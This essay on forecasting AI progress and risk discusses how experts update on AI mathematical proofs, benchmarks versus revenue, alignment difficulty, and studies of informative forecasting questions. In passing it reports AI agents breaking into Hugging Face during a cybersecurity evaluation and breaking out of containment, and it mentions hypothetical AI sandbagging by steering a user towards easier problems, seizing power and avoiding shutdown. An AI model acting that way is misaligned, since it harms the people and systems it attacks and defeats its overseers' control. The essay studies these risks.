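Aaronson at first left the date open, saying it might be the next day or a year away. He wrote "not far" a day later, after OpenAI released its proof about matrix multiplication. That evening, another OpenAI proof settled almost exactly how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, if each step can only add and scale numbers. As before, Aaronson was most surprised by the proof that no faster method of this kind can exist. Proving P ≠ NP requires the same sort of limit.

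Fortnow thinks several steps are missing between VP ≠ VNP and settling P versus NP. On the blog Computational Complexity, he writes that the closest counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary computation would show that circuits of logical operations, with a limited size and number of layers, can't count the solutions to NP problems. VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply this, and even the counterpart would be weaker than a proof that no circuits of manageable size can solve all NP problems, which would settle P versus NP. In his December post there, he adds that a proof would have to rule out every possible setting of a neural network's weights, when nobody really knows why neural networks are so powerful.

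They could therefore learn the same thing from the November proofs and still disagree widely. As a made-up example, suppose both raised from 30% to 70% their probability that AI can invent powerful new methods for proving such limits.

| View | Chance of a P ≠ NP proof within ten years if AI has this ability | Chance if it doesn't | Before November | After November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Aaronson's | 80% | 10% | 31% | 59% |
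| Like Fortnow's | 5% | 1% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

Aaronson must believe that an AI able to prove limits on algebraic calculations can probably do so for ordinary computation too. Fortnow must believe that this step is so large that AI won't manage it for decades. Fortnow's technical points show that the November proofs don't carry over to P versus NP, but his prediction depends on whether the ability to find such proofs carries over, and his points are much weaker evidence about that. But Aaronson's prediction is hard to score, because he gave neither a date nor a probability.

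Fortnow's counterpart would be a good test. If AI proved it within a year or two, he would lose one of his main reasons for doubt. If AI instead proved dozens more limits on algebraic calculations and none on logical circuits, Aaronson should become less confident.

### From scores to practical effects

Two people can also agree about AI's future test scores and disagree by decades about when its effects will come. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. When they compared views, Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that it is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, rather than how fast they expect scores to rise.

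Suppose a forecaster with Lifland's outlook and another with Erdil's both see a 50% chance that an AI will get a very high score on some benchmark next year. The first might put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80% if that happens and 40% if it doesn't, so a high score would raise their estimate from 60% to 80%. The second might say 12% and 8%, and go from 10% to 12%. The high score would move them further apart, though neither would have made a mistake. It also wouldn't be evidence for one outlook over the other, because both forecasters thought it equally likely.

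This helps explain why AI Digest's respondents with short timelines were no more accurate about 2025 than those with long ones.

A benchmark can differ greatly from the work it represents. In 2025 the best AI score on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, passed the level set by human experts. But Epoch AI points out that the problems give clear feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score on RE-Bench therefore doesn't imply that AI can automate AI research.

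Measures of usefulness should distinguish between short and long timelines better than benchmark scores do. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the main exception to this slower growth in usefulness. Three more years of growth at the 2025 rate would take the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI above $3 trillion, which would make timelines of several decades harder to defend. If revenue growth stalled while benchmark scores kept rising, people with short timelines should trust benchmarks less.

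### What the Riemann proof means for danger

The longest chain of inference in the debate over AI runs from mathematics to human extinction. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky compared the Riemann proof to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Uranium at 15% isn't weapons-grade, but the process that made it might soon produce weapons-grade uranium. Yudkowsky fears that the methods behind the proof might likewise soon produce something dangerous once developers apply them to improving AI.

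Häggström considers the upheaval in mathematics "small potatoes" compared with what AI could do next. He thinks skill at AI research overlaps with skill at mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and AI advanced enormously in all three over the past year. He therefore thinks that within months AI may be able to start improving itself in a self-reinforcing cycle, which could lead to a superintelligence that takes control of the world from people.

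In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that certain events should cause alarm, including AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving Millennium Prize Problems. He wrote this in September 2026, after both had happened, so hindsight may have made the agreement seem clearer than it was. But anyone who did hold that view should have made most of their update by September, leaving less to make in November.

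Bostrom's story of a machine that rebuilds the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis concerns a different danger. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Claude did nothing like this, but that is only slightly reassuring, because nobody thought the Claude of 2026 could have.

The weakest inference may be from success in mathematics to success at other tasks. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. But he thinks proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work needed to improve AI models. If so, AI progress could speed up before AI becomes good at ordinary tasks.

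Snider argues that the proof is good news for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. One plan is to have AI do the research, but the usual objection is that an AI clever enough for this would be too dangerous to trust. Snider thinks Claude may be a counterexample, because it did superhuman mathematics and seems trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. If Claude had said the problem was beyond it, or steered Alpöge towards an easier one, Snider doubts that Alpöge would have noticed. An AI that could work through 175,000 files of proof might also be able to work out what happens inside neural networks.

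Claude's good behaviour is weaker evidence than this suggests. An AI with bad intentions might also have proved the hypothesis honestly, because it had no reason not to or because it expected people to check. If a trustworthy system would behave this well 99% of the time and an untrustworthy one 80%, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Other systems behaved much worse that year. Snider himself mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Another reader questioned his claim that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy, and asked how the two differ, if not in the use of robots.

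The most important objection, from a commenter called Random Developer, is that the good news depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that can prove the hypothesis might also solve alignment. But the commenter suspects that robust alignment is much harder than P versus NP, or even impossible. In that case, the same AI would be excellent at helping to build more powerful AI long before it made lasting progress on safety.

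The chain calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the proof raises the probability that AI will soon do advanced research from 30% to 70%, and that the chance of a catastrophe without such AI is 15%.

| How hard alignment is | Chance of catastrophe with AI that does advanced research | Overall chance before the proof | Overall chance after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI could solve it | 10% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
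| Such AI could not solve it | 50% | 25.5% | 39.5% |

The proof lowers the chance of catastrophe if such AI could solve alignment and raises it if not. With these invented numbers, the proof is good news overall only to someone who is more than 87.5% sure that it could. Snider's argument depends on that confidence and on some assurance that developers would use the AI for safety research in time. Yudkowsky's and Häggström's arguments depend on mathematical skill carrying over to AI research before alignment is solved.

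### Do accurate forecasters agree about risk?

With so many uncertain links, it would help to know whether to trust the people who forecast near-term events best. The XPT's organisers hoped to find out by comparing participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant.

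This means that nobody can yet cite the tournament's short-run results as evidence for their own view of extinction risk. It doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for judging such risks, because fewer than a quarter of the tournament's questions had answers by then, and some of those had little to do with AI.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, or 3.2 bits, and a no would favour the superforecasters by an eighth of a bit. Even a yes would mainly show who was right about when AGI would arrive, and a forecaster could be right about that but wrong about whether AGI is dangerous.

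### Choosing tests by how much they would change people's minds

People can avoid some of these arguments by deciding beforehand which results would matter. A question's value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief about something else. It depends on how much each answer would change that belief and how likely they think each answer is.

One way to calculate how far an update should travel is to square the changes in belief, as Augenblick and Rabin do in their measure of movement. Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and is considering three possible events. Their uncertainty about the catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

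| Event | Chance it happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI attempts to seize power | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| AI fails a difficult safety test | 30% | 20% | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| AI passes a benchmark that it should pass | 95% | 10.2% | 6.2% | 0.1% |

An attempt to seize power would change their mind most, but it is so unlikely that the safety test is more informative on average. The benchmark is almost useless for this purpose, even though its result might get far more attention.

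In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find informative questions. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change this estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram that shows such events and how much each would change the final probability.

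The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year, keep 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or cause one of several similar harms.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with the ten AI questions with the most users on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. Among those due later, they were 11 times as informative, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

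| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty resolved |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of basic rights | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Researchers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI | Website | 0.28% |
| A machine passes a long-standing Turing test bet | Website | 0.27% |
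| Machines match human intelligence | Website | 0.14% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new questions, because people wrote them to be informative about extinction, while many popular questions interest people for their own sake. The improvement also started from a very low level, since even the best new question would resolve only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty.

Eight forecasters is a very small sample, and they gave some of their answers in under a minute. They were also relatively sceptical about AI risk. The experts, whom the researchers found partly through the study's funders, were mostly worried, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%. The experts tended to prefer questions about alignment and advanced capabilities, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, but the researchers can't separate the effect of the participants'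 professions from that of their existing views. No one knows yet whether participants will change their minds as much as they predicted, though the researchers hope to check this from 2030.

### When both sides look for the deciding question

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project on whether people who disagree about AI risk could find near-term events that would bring their views closer together. In 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts worked on this for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

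The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged in their estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their estimates.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas of thinking by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often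 driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

So it isn't surprising that progress in many AI capabilities turned out to be a poor test of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would be reassured if it was no. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that answering one of the top questions would close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants, or about 5% of the gap.

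Conservation of expected evidence helps explain why no single question did better. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can think there is at most a 0.8% chance that they will ever reach 15%, so they can't expect any question to bring them close to the concerned participants' estimates. A concerned participant at 20%, by contrast, could consistently think it 80% likely that they would soon fall to 1%, but few of them expected anything by 2030 to reassure them that much.

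With only 22 participants, the project can't show how most experts or forecasters would respond. The organisers recruited the concerned group through staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community, which has long worried about AI. They also didn't ask how the questions were related, so nobody knows how far several answers together would close the gap. Rosenberg (2025) later presented the project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

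Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars in other adversarial collaborations responded when asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

In 2023 the sceptics said they would be moved by real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities rather than by more theory. The Hugging Face break-in was such a demonstration, whether or not it meets the exact terms of any of the project's questions. If they meant what they said, it should have raised their estimates. But a sceptic who tripled their estimate would only go from 0.12% to 0.36%.
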